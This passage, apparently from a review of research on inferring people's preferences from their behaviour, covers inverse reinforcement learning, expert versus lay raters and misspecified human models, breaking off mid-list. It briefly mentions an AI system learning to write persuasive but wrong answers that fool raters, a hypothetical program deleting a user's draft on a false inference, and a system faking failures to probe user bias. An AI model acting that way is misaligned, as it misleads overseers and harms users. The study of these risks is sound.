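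The guarantee behind this method holds only if transitions involve no chance and rewards depend only on the state. Kang adds that the states must be suitably connected and that training must reach its exact optimum, and shows that the ambiguity can return if any of these conditions fails. Assuming that rewards depend only on the state may be reasonable for an ant that has to move forward. For Nadia, this assumption would select the neutral account, because it rules out her disliking or enjoying servicing. If she actually finds it a chore, the prediction for the mechanic would be 50 percent instead of 5.

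Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change over time. This makes the problem harder because there is a missing number for every state at every moment. They choose among the rewards that fit by assuming either that the reward changes as rarely as possible or that it combines very few features. They present the preference for rare changes as a case of Occam's razor. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, they apply the razor only to the reward, with the planner already fixed, so it can't select a strange planner. But like the anchor, the preference for rare changes is an assumption about what people want, and someone whose tastes change often would violate it.

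### Adding a second environment

We can better learn how Nadia feels about servicing by hiring the mechanic and watching what she does. If she then services her bike on 5 percent of Sundays, the log odds are about −3, so the reward for servicing is 3 lower than the reward for leaving the bike. Before the mechanic came, servicing had an advantage of 1. The prospect of a good bike must therefore have been worth 4, and a good week must be worth 4/0.8 = 5 more than a bad one. Only the chore account fits both periods, though it would fit equally well with a constant added to every reward.

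Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, in maximum-entropy IRL, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from optimal behavior for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. This works because, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, a false reward must differ from the true one by a potential term in both environments to fit the behavior. The potential term depends on the transitions, so the two environments usually require different changes to the reward, and then no false reward can fit both.

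To be "sufficiently different", the environments must differ in what Nadia's actions accomplish. Suppose a service raised the chance of a good week from 30 to 80 percent, and a wet autumn lowered both figures by 10 points. A service would still raise the chance by 50 points, so she would behave exactly as before under any reward, and the observer would learn nothing new from the autumn.

For some purposes, an observer may not need to know the full reward. Rawat and Rust cite *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proves that, under a condition on how the environments differ, what an observer learns in them carries over to new environments even if he can't recover the full reward.

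The method also assumes that Nadia wants the same things in both environments and knows what has changed. If she never read the notice about the mechanic, she will keep servicing her bike on 73 percent of Sundays, and an observer who assumes she knows about the mechanic will conclude that she enjoys servicing it. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It is especially doubtful just after a change, when the observer hopes to learn most. He could wait until she has had time to notice the mechanic, but her tastes might have changed by then.

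### People who look further ahead

Observing people with different discount factors can help identify a reward, just as observing one person in different environments can. Suppose Tom shares Nadia's reward, in which servicing is a chore, but has a discount factor of 0.4. For him, a good bike next week is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, so servicing is worth 1 less than leaving the bike, and he does it on 27 percent of Sundays. An observer who knows both discount factors can work out the reward by comparing Tom's behavior with Nadia's.

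In practice the observer would rarely know the discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study the case where they are unknown or wrong. In one of their examples, some intensive care units take patients off ventilators sooner than others, perhaps because they give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition. For maximum-entropy IRL, they show that if the discount factors are wrong, either no reward fits, so the observer can at least tell that something is wrong, or exactly one reward fits and it may be false.

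The second result is easy to produce with Nadia and Tom. Suppose the observer thinks that Tom's discount factor is 0.6. He will infer that a bad week has a reward of −10 and a service has a reward of −7, since 0.8 × 10 − 7 = 1 and 0.6 × 10 − 7 = −1. These rewards fit both people's behavior perfectly, but they lead him to predict that Nadia would service her bike on about 0.1 percent of Sundays once the mechanic comes, when the true figure is 5 percent.

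Yao and colleagues developed two algorithms that learn the discount factors and the reward together. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit. Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that experts with different horizons identify both the rewards and the discount factors, but Yao and colleagues offer this as an observation about practice, not a theorem. Different horizons don't identify both for our cyclists. If a third cyclist shares the reward and has a discount factor of 0.6, he services his bike on half of all Sundays. The observer can still fit all three cyclists with his false reward by assuming that the third has a discount factor of 0.7.

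Inferring rewards from several people's behavior also requires that they want the same thing. Doctors in two units may differ in how they weigh a patient's comfort against the risk of a setback, and an observer who assumes they have the same reward function would mistake this for a difference in foresight.

### Routes on a map

Route choice has been the most successful application of these methods. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum-entropy IRL to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths in held-out data. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used IRL to improve route recommendations in Google Maps, which is the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. Its reward function represents how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

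The method works well for roads partly because the missing potential matters little there. A road from A to B will still lead to B next year. If we ignore discounting, a potential term adds Φ(B) − Φ(A) to the reward for driving along it. Over a whole route, these terms cancel except at the two ends, so every route from the same start to the same destination gains or loses the same amount. Equivalent rewards therefore rank these routes identically. If a road closes, some routes disappear, but the order of the others stays the same. Nadia's mechanic, by contrast, caused trouble because he changed what an existing action led to.

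The improvement in recommendations is good evidence that the learned reward is useful for choosing routes, but weaker evidence that it describes what drivers want. Like the driver who had never heard of the shortcut, drivers may avoid a street because they don't know enough about it, not because they dislike it. To tell which, the engineers would need evidence from outside the trips, such as measured travel times.

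### Errors that follow a person everywhere

All these remedies assume logit choice. If the observer doesn't know the planner, changing the environment can rule out some planners. If Nadia's rate of servicing falls from 73 to 5 percent when the mechanic arrives, she can't have both a fixed reward of 1 for servicing and a planner that considers only the immediate reward, because then her behavior would not have changed.

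Changing the environment cannot rule out the sign flip. A planner for several environments takes both the reward and the transitions as inputs, and Armstrong and Mindermann's negation works for each environment separately. Suppose Nadia hates a smooth ride, enjoys servicing for its own sake, and uses a perverse version of logit choice that favors worse options. Before the mechanic comes, her dislike of the smooth week ahead outweighs her enjoyment of servicing, so servicing is the worse option and she does it on 73 percent of Sundays. Once he comes, servicing brings only enjoyment, so it is the better option and she does it on 5 percent. Watching her in more environments could not distinguish this account from the ordinary one. A planner that ignores the reward and lists what she does in each environment also fits.

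Like the assumption that more food is better, knowing that Nadia dislikes riding a bad bike would rule out the sign flip but not a planner that ignores her dislike.

More ordinary errors can also go undetected. Suppose Nadia has present bias, with b = 0.5, and a bad week costs her 10. On Sunday, a good bike next week feels worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to her, the same as for someone without present bias who loses 5 in a bad week. Both people service their bikes on 73 percent of Sundays before the mechanic comes and on 5 percent afterwards. Without her bias, Nadia would have serviced her bike on 99 percent of Sundays before the mechanic came, so a reminder might have helped her, but the other person has no bias to correct.

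An observer who suspects present bias can design an environment to detect it. He could ask both people to decide a week in advance whether to service the bike, so that the effort and the benefit both lie in the future. Nadia would choose to service it 88 percent of the time, and the other person 69 percent. This test works because he suspects a specific error and knows how it would affect their choices. He would need a different test for a different error, and he can't test for errors he hasn't thought of.

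### Changing what the person experiences

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an error in how people perceive the results of their choices. A user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, and an AI system sees her choices but not the results. She learns by *Thompson sampling*: each time, she draws one plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs, takes the option with the highest draw, and updates her beliefs after seeing the result. A biased user learns the same way but sometimes mistakes a success for a failure or the reverse. The system has to work out whether the user is biased.

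They first consider a *static* bias, in which the chance of misperceiving a result is always the same. Suppose four recipe websites have success rates of 20, 50, 60 and 35 percent. The user recognizes 75 percent of successes and mistakes 15 percent of failures for successes, so to her the sites seem to succeed 27, 45, 51 and 36 percent of the time. An unbiased user of four sites that really have these rates would have the same experiences and form the same beliefs. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two users start with the same beliefs, their choices have the same distribution over any length of time, so a system that sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user it is watching.

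In this example the bias doesn't change how the sites rank, so the user still learns which one is best. A stronger bias can reverse the ranking. If she recognizes only 30 percent of successes and mistakes 80 percent of failures for successes, a site that succeeds 20 percent of the time seems to succeed 70 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 60 percent of the time seems to succeed 50 percent. She comes to favor the worse site and behaves like an unbiased user who has found the better one.

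The simulation results match the theorem. Biechy and colleagues gave up to 800 choices from each user to two standard classification programs and the theoretically best decision rule. All three identified the biased users 50 percent of the time. This holds only if the system knows neither the results nor the true success rates. A simulated observer who saw the results could tell the users apart. For recipe sites, the system could also try the recipes itself.

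Biechy and colleagues then turn to *confirmation bias*, in which a user who is confident in an option tends to see its failures as successes. They prove that, under certain conditions on her initial beliefs, such a user may choose an inferior option forever. Each misperceived failure makes her more confident, which makes her more likely to misperceive the next one. In one set of 4,000 simulated users, 1,824 got stuck with an option that succeeded half the time and came to believe it almost always succeeded.

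The same stubbornness lets the system detect the bias. The system makes the user's favored option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence and switches, while a user with strong confirmation bias sees the failures as successes and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the biased user is confident enough at the start, a finite number of failures lets the system classify users from their next choice with arbitrarily small error. By their formula, 260 failures are enough to guarantee one target accuracy, but in simulations 16 were enough to classify 95 percent of users correctly. A gentler version, which leaves the user free to choose and makes the option fail only when she picks it, took 27 rounds but imposed 9.6 failures on the average unbiased user instead of 16.1.

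Imposed failures don't always reveal a static bias. A user who sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for a success perceives an imposed failure exactly as an unbiased user does, so the two remain indistinguishable. If she does mistake some failures for successes, imposed failures affect the two users differently, but Biechy and colleagues don't calculate by how much.

They conclude that robust alignment requires active intervention, which goes beyond what they prove. They prove that watching is not enough when the bias is static, but their guarantee that intervention works is for confirmation bias. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether a system could detect confirmation bias just by watching. If it could, intervention would be unnecessary in the main case where they show it works.

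The test also relies on the user being one of a few possible types, much as the observer's inference relied on Maria using one of two planners. Real users may stay with a failing option out of habit or because their goals have changed. Biechy and colleagues did not test people, but they tried a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the observer. It did no better than chance when given only the choices. When it also had a record of the imposed failures, its yes-or-no answers were 68 percent accurate, and its confidence scores separated the two kinds of user considerably better than those answers did.

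Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and argue that systems should never fabricate results. Fabricated results also make the user's response harder to interpret. If the system makes a good recipe site fail, the unbiased user abandons it, while the user who dismisses the failures keeps a belief that may well be true.

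## Choosers who are known to make few mistakes

If an observer knows that certain people make few mistakes, or that nobody's mistakes exceed a certain size, he only has to assume a limit on how far mistakes lead people astray. He doesn't have to think of every kind of error, such as present bias or confirmation bias.

### What pharmacists buy

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 of its own. Both had the same dose, directions and active ingredient. People who buy Bayer may get something for the extra $4.30, such as a more reliable product or the comfort of a familiar name, or they may overestimate the brand. Their purchases fit both explanations. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) tries to separate the two by studying what people buy when they know a lot about medicines.

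They used a panel run by the market research company Nielsen, in which 125,114 American households scanned the barcodes of their purchases between 2004 and 2011. Two surveys asked panel members about their occupation, and one also asked them to pick the active ingredients of five brands of headache medicine from a list. The average respondent got 59 percent right, nurses 85 percent, pharmacists 89 percent and physicians 90 percent.

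| Household's main shopper | Store brands' share of headache pills bought |
|---|---|
| Average | 74% |
| Knows none of the five ingredients | Just over 60% |
| Knows all five | Nearly 85% |
| Pharmacist | 91% |

Even the pharmacists' remaining 9 percent may not reflect a taste for brands, since the store brand is sometimes sold out and other family members also shop. Among the few pharmacists who lived alone, national brands made up 5 percent.

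People who want to save money may both buy store brands and read labels, so the link with ingredient knowledge could be misleading. Occupation is better evidence, because a preference for cheap aspirin rarely leads anyone to become a pharmacist. Bronnenberg and colleagues compared people who shopped at the same chain, in the same area and quarter, and adjusted for income, age and other characteristics. Pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points more likely than other shoppers to buy the store brand, and other health workers were 8 points more likely. The gap for pharmacists and physicians was about as large among people who were not currently working, so free samples and staff discounts probably don't explain it.

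### The same wants, different knowledge

Bronnenberg and colleagues fix the planner only for the experts, by assuming that they judge the brand correctly. Other shoppers may misjudge its quality, exaggerate the risk of a bad pill or pay too much attention to the packaging. In the model, a shopper buys Bayer if she believes it is worth at least $4.30 more to her than the store brand. If she believes it is worth $5 more but it is really worth only $1 more, she buys it and loses $3.30. Observing her choices at other prices would show that she believes it is worth $5 more, but not that it is really worth only $1 more.

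To find the $1, they assume that the brand's true value is the same for informed and uninformed shoppers, after adjusting for income and the other characteristics, so the two groups want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it. Without this assumption, a pharmacist's purchases would be evidence only of what pharmacists want.

Some of the data support the assumption. Health workers choose much the same active ingredients and forms of pill as everyone else. Pharmacists and physicians are no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda, so they don't seem to have a general taste for cheap products. Among shoppers who know all five ingredients and firmly believe that store brands are just as safe, the gap between pharmacists or physicians and everyone else falls from 15 points to 3, which could be due to chance. This is consistent with knowledge causing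 the gap, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because these shoppers buy store brands 87 percent of the time, which leaves no room for a 15-point gap.

The results for chefs are harder to interpret. Chefs are 12 percentage points more likely than similar shoppers to buy store-brand pantry staples, as one would expect from people who know about food. But they are also 11 points more likely to buy store-brand headache pills. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of chefs' knowledge carries over to medicines. But chefs may just care less about brands, in which case their grocery shopping is a poor guide to what other people want.

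Under this method, buying a national brand does not automatically count as a mistake. Across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef reduces the chance of buying the national brand by only 2 percent on average. If chefs judge food well, most people who pay extra for a branded cereal or cola are not making a mistake.

Several things could break the assumption:

- **Experts may want something different.** A pharmacist who handles hundreds of boxes a day may get no comfort from a familiar one, while a worried parent may find that comfort well worth $4.30. Bronnenberg and colleagues argue that any remaining difference in tastes probably makes them underestimate mistakes, because physicians are likely to care more about the quality of medicine. That argument covers a taste for quality but not a need for comfort.
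- **Believing in the brand may make it work.** Drugs have placebo effects related to their brand. If Bayer relieves a headache better because the buyer trusts it, telling her that the pills are identical takes away something she was right to pay for. Her purchases would look the same if she were simply mistaken.
- **The experts may be wrong.** The American drug regulator once found that a generic antidepressant performed less well than the branded version, probably because of its coating. If pharmacists overlooked such a difference, the method would count their error as the true preference and other people's good choices as mistakes.

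### The cost of the mistakes

Americans spend about $2.9 billion a year on the headache remedies in the study. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everyone chose like a pharmacist or physician and prices stayed the same, the national brands' share of pills would fall from 26 to 12 percent, and shoppers would spend 13.5 percent less. But the gain to shoppers would be worth only about 4 percent of what they now spend, because the model assumes that many of the people who switch would lose some real benefit they got from the brand, though that benefit was worth less than they paid for it.

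If the brands had no real value to anyone, shoppers would save the whole price difference by switching, or about a quarter of their spending at the reported prices. The estimated gain depends heavily on how much of the perceived value is real. The experts' purchases help to estimate this, but only when combined with assumptions about the shape of the distribution of people's tastes and how companies set prices. If the makers of national brands cut their prices in response, the gain would rise to about 15 percent. Bronnenberg and colleagues describe these welfare results as suggestive illustrations and rely more on the differences in purchases.

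### A limit on misjudged trade-offs

Often nobody knows who the experts are. de Clippel and Rozen (2018), in *Consumer Theory with Misperceived Tastes*, instead limit how badly any shopper can misjudge her own tastes. Their starting point is the *marginal rate of substitution*, the amount of one good she would give up for a little more of another. A shopper who maximizes her utility and buys some of both goods sets this rate equal to the ratio of their prices. In their model she may miss by a limited percentage:

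1 − ε ≤ (true rate of substitution) / (price ratio) ≤ 1 / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.2, the true rate lies between 80 and 125 percent of the price ratio. The model does not specify the cause of her error, which could be a persuasive salesperson or an eye-catching display. At ε = 0 there is no misperception, and the test is a slightly stricter version of Afriat's.

The observer recovers a set of possible preferences, which grows with ε. Shopper A, who passed Afriat's test, bought 4 kilos of rice and 1 kilo of beans when rice cost half as much as beans. If she judges her tastes correctly, she likes this at least as much as 3 kilos of beans, which would have cost the same. With ε = 0.2, an extra kilo of rice may really be worth only 0.4 kilos of beans to her. Her purchase would then be worth 2.6 kilos of beans, so the observer can still be sure that she likes it better than 2.5 kilos, but not that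 she likes it at least as much as 3.

More data can narrow the set. Suppose ε is 0.3 and someone buys 2 kilos of each food when they cost the same, and again when rice costs 1.5 times as much. The first purchase puts her true rate at this bundle between 0.7 and 1.43, and the second puts it between 1.05 and 2.14, so it must lie between 1.05 and 1.43.

de Clippel and Rozen also use the smallest ε that fits a record as a measure of inconsistency. For Shopper B, who failed Afriat's test, it is one half. His two bundles would be equally good if he always traded a kilo of rice for a kilo of beans. To remove the contradiction, his true rate must be above 1 on the trip when the price ratio was 1/2, or below 1 on the trip when it was 2. Either way he has misjudged the trade-off by a factor of at least two. This measure is never smaller than Afriat's, by which B wasted a third of his money.

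But the smallest ε that fits may be well below the true one. If B's utility function is √x + √y and he mixed up the price tags, his true rate differed from the price ratio by a factor of four on both trips, which requires ε = 0.75. An observer who allowed only 0.6 could still fit the record, but would rule out the correct explanation. Shopper A's record fits even with ε = 0, however badly she misjudges her tastes. So a record of purchases can set a lower limit on ε, but the upper limit has to come from somewhere else, such as tasks where the observer knows the person's goal.

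### People who improve with practice

A person may also make many mistakes at first and few later. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who acts repeatedly and learns from the reward she receives each time. The observer sees her actions but not her rewards.

One version assumes only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average loss per round, compared with acting optimally from the start, shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. She may learn in any way and make any kind of mistake, as long as her mistakes become rare or small enough.

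Under this assumption, the observer can learn what is best for her just by predicting that she will repeat her last action. If each reward is between 0 and 1, his predictions lose at most 1 more in total than she lost while learning. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that he can't count on learning anything else about her rewards. Suppose Omar moves to a new city with three bakeries, tries each a few times and then always goes to the first. The observer can conclude that neither of the others is better, but he can't tell whether Omar finds the second almost as good or terrible. If the first bakery closes, the observer won't know which of the other two to recommend.

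The observer learns more if Omar's behavior approaches logit choice, because a logit chooser keeps visiting every bakery and reveals how he compares them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the observer treat all of Omar's visits, even the early ones, as if they came from a single logit chooser. Suppose σ = 1 and Omar visits each of the three bakeries 10 times while he is learning, then splits his later visits 70, 20 and 10 percent among them. The true difference in value between the first two bakeries is the natural logarithm of 70/20, about 1.25. The observer would estimate about 1.15 after 300 more visits and about 1.24 after 3,000, because the early mistakes become a smaller share of the data.

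This result needs much stronger assumptions. The observer must know σ, and Omar's beliefs about the bakeries must converge to the truth. The simulated users whose confirmation bias kept them with a worse option would violate both the convergence assumption and the no-regret assumption. The error bound also applies only once Omar has tried every option, which may take a long time if there are many.

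When actions have later consequences, the observer also can't tell how good each state is, as with Nadia and her bicycle. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the values of the actions in each state add up to a known total. They acknowledge that logit choice doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, and they leave open whether their results hold when rewards vary by chance.

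### Expert and lay raters

Developers who train AI systems on human feedback could use the pharmacist strategy by treating expert raters as the benchmark for lay raters. Recent comparisons show that the two groups can judge the same answers quite differently.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 responds to people in distress. They took about 3,000 posts from Reddit and had the model answer each in its default style, as a friend, and as a therapist. Replies in the friend style more often endorsed the writer's view of events or her moral judgment of other people. Replies in the therapist style more often offered another way to see the situation. If someone writes that her sister ignored her on purpose, a reply can comfort her without agreeing that it was on purpose.

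Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay raters then examined a sample of the replies. By majority vote, the lay raters detected only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts identified, although the questionnaire asked them to look for endorsement. They also rated the styles about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model fitted to these scores would have little basis for discouraging endorsement.

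*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three systems favorably and about equally, so their ratings gave little guidance for choosing among them. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts were more consistent than crowd workers. For the conversations in question, no expert read a reply as dismissive when another read it as validating.

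### Knowledge or values

A developer who trains on expert ratings instead of lay ratings assumes that experts know more than lay raters but want the same thing for the user. The cases of endorsement that lay raters missed seem to reflect a gap in knowledge, since the raters were trying to find them. The similar helpfulness scores are harder to interpret, because lay raters may have failed to notice the endorsement or may have noticed it and not minded.

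The pharmacist study suggests a way to find out, because it checked whether the gap between experts and others remained among well-informed shoppers. A developer could likewise point out the endorsement to lay raters and ask them to score the replies again. If their scores moved toward the experts', knowledge would explain much of the difference, and if they didn't, the two groups would probably want different things from a supportive reply. Chi and colleagues had the experts identify behaviors in the replies but don't report how helpful the experts found the replies, so their data can't settle this. They also note that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone has been treated unfairly.

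Experts can also value the wrong thing for a particular user. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. A patient who can't follow an accurate answer may be worse off than one who gets a simpler answer, and the patient knows whether they understand an answer while the physician doesn't.

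Groups of users can also differ in what they choose. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) asked people in urban India to choose between Verity, a chatbot that declined to prescribe medicine, and another called Max. Among participants with more education, 64 percent chose Verity, compared with only 28 percent of those with less. Several participants said that a consultation without a prescription had little value. They may have been wrong about when medicine helps, in which case information could change their minds. But if seeing a doctor costs someone a day's wages, she may have good reason to want a prescription right away, and knowing more about medicine would not change that.

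### When the experts disagree

The benchmark is least reliable where developers most need it. Chi and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Their two experts reached 0.80 on whether a reply was soothing but only 0.40 on endorsement, the behavior lay raters missed most often. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, labeling texts. Experts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on texts that several language models labeled alike, but only 60 percent on texts where the models disagreed.

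Suppose the labels are yes or no, and all experts are equally accurate and make their errors independently. Two experts will agree 60 percent of the time if each is right about 72 percent of the time, but also if each is right only about 28 percent of the time. Like the sign flip in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, switching from one accuracy to the other reverses every conclusion and leaves the data unchanged. A majority vote among three experts raises accuracy from 72 to 81 percent in the first case and lowers it from 28 to 19 percent in the second. To use the vote, a developer has to assume that the experts are right more often than not.

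That assumption is usually safe for pharmacists and aspirin. It is less safe for raters when an AI system has learned to write answers they find convincing, because a persuasive error can mislead most of them at once. Adding more raters then makes the wrong answer look more certain. Practice may not help either. The learners that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study improve because they receive the true reward after every action. A rater who scores one reply to a stranger's post usually doesn't find out whether it helped the stranger.

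## Measuring the bias on tasks where the goal is known

An observer who knows what someone is trying to achieve can see how far she falls short, and can then correct for the same errors when her goal is unknown. Suppose the canteen offers Maria two vouchers of equal value, and she takes the one by the till 73 percent of the time. Being by the till must then add 1 to the log odds that she takes a voucher. She also takes cake over fruit 73 percent of the time on days when the cake is by the till. An observer who corrects for the till would conclude that she likes cake and fruit equally. Without that correction, the observer would conclude that cake is worth 1 more to her than fruit (at σ = 1).

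The correction assumes that the till attracts her to food as strongly as to vouchers. Before relying on that assumption, the observer might ask how much harm a slightly wrong model of her would do.

### What a wrong model costs

A model of a person is *misspecified* if it differs from how she turns her goals into behavior. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which differences the standard models are robust to. It considers an observer with unlimited data who fits a reward function using the wrong planner, and compares that reward function with the true one.

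| Assumed planner | When the fitted reward has the right optimal policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Logit choice | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | Only if the model is right except for the amount of noise |
| Maximum entropy | No simple condition | Only if the model is right except for the amount of noise |

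In the logit model in this table, the person values the future as if she will act optimally from then on. This model allows for mistakes more than the other two do, but it doesn't help when a bias makes someone choose the worse option most of the time, as the till might make Maria do.

None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about the consequences of actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far off the inferred reward can be. Their distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor or in the assumed consequences of actions can produce a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large.

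Nadia, the cyclist, shows how this can happen. Her discount factor is 0.8, a week on a bad bike lowers her reward by 5 and a service lowers it by 3, so servicing the bike is worth 0.8 × 5 − 3 = 1 more than leaving it. Suppose the observer thinks her discount factor is 0.81. Her behavior then fits a reward function in which a bad week lowers her reward by 1,000 and a service lowers it by 809, because 0.81 × 1,000 − 809 = 1. But at her true discount factor, servicing the bike would be worth 9 less than leaving it, because 0.8 × 1,000 − 809 = −9, so a machine that optimized this reward for her would never service it.

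The error is so large only because the observer allowed such high costs. If he had known that a bad week costs her 5, he would have estimated the cost of a service at 3.05 instead of 3, and the machine would have given her the right advice. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is not excluded.

They also prove that for any model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward, two almost opposite reward functions can lead to almost identical behavior. For example, suppose Maria hardly cares whether she eats cake or fruit. If cake is worth 0.01 more to her than fruit, she takes it on 50.25 percent of days, and if it is worth 0.01 less, on 49.75 percent. A bias that shifts her choices by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred ranking. The mistake would make very little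 difference to her in this example, but the distance doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also have a negative result, for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state but whose inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. But this person is contrived, because the distribution of her actions peaks sharply at exactly the actions in the data.

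To rule out such cases, Hong and colleagues assume, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. They also assume that the data single out one reward, which excludes the ambiguity in Nadia's example. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions, between the model and the person's behavior.

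If the model is wrong only about the discount factor, they show that this divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in the discount factor / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the limit is 50. But the divergence in such a task can never exceed about 22, so the limit is uninformative for a bias of this size. It guarantees that the error disappears as the model improves, but not that a realistic model is good enough.

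Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the model of a person's behavior affect the reward inferred from it. In small grid worlds, simulated people walked toward a goal of unknown value, past lava and a smaller reward, and slipped in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others cared too little about the future. The researchers also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the program had to infer where the pad was. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model.

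Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, and the reward estimates improved as they gradually changed the assumed model from near-optimal play to the imitation. The final estimate was bound to be good, because the model and the behavior were then the same. It is more informative that a nearly correct model didn't lead to a terrible estimate. This is encouraging, but each of these tasks required inferring only a single number.

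Programs that infer rewards commonly assume logit choice for everyone, which can make them learn much less accurately. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), the harm from this assumption was much greater than the differences in how well a program could learn from people with different, correctly modeled biases. In one example, a person who sees only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't notice a better one further away. A program that assumes logit choice infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. According to Hong and colleagues, this work also shows that a program with a correct model of a person's bias can sometimes learn more from her than from someone who acts optimally.

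### Tennis players and a known reward

A professional tennis player presumably wants to win. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) used this assumption to test how well top players choose the direction of their serves. Their data, from the Match Charting Project, record whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body.

If both players are in a Nash equilibrium, the server should be equally likely to win the game with any of the directions she mixes. If one were better, she would gain by using it more often. Anderson and colleagues tested this prediction and rejected it. They then calculated the best way for each server to play against a given receiver using dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state by accounting for the value of the states that may follow. For most elite servers, the calculated strategy gave a significantly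 higher chance of winning than the one they used. GCER's *Fall 2022 Featured Research Profile* (2022), a summary from Georgetown University, includes Roger Federer among the players who could have gained just by changing where they served at different stages of a game.

Small errors on single points add up over a game. Suppose a server wins 70 percent of points when she serves left and 60 percent when she serves right. If she serves to each side half the time, she wins 65 percent of points and about 83 percent of her service games. If she always served left, she would win 70 percent of points and about 90 percent of her service games, at least until the receiver adapted.

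Because Anderson and colleagues take the reward as known, they can attribute the whole shortfall to the planner. They don't need to assume that players are consistent or that their errors take a particular form. But the shortfall alone doesn't explain why players serve as they do. A player may have false beliefs about the receiver, or she may know the best strategy and find it hard to break a habit. An observer who wanted to use her tennis to interpret her other choices would need to know which is true, because he could infer little about her behavior elsewhere from a false belief about one receiver.

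Players may also want something besides winning. *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (2026) estimates that a large majority of professional tennis players also care about how they play, and that most systematically give up some chance of success for it, with noticeable effects on match results and expected earnings. Anderson and colleagues assume that players only want to win, so they interpret a server's repeated choice of a less successful direction as a mistake, but she could also be choosing that serve because she enjoys it.

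So even in tennis, we have to make a normative assumption to say that the players' goal is to win. The prize money makes this assumption plausible, but a slight preference for a particular serve is enough to explain a small shortfall. One could show players the calculated odds and see whether they change their serves. If they do, the shortfall was probably a mistake. It could still be a mistake if they don't, because they might be unable to change.

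### Learning the planner from examples

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have a program learn a person's bias without being told what kind of bias to look for. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program built on the assumption that she cares too much about the present might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so she can write it again.

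Shah and colleagues simulated people walking around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Their program represents the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The program can fit behavior by adjusting the network when the rewards are known, or by holding the network fixed and adjusting the rewards.

Their first algorithm uses tasks with known rewards:

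1. Fit the planner to a person's behavior on 7,000 maps for which the rewards are known.
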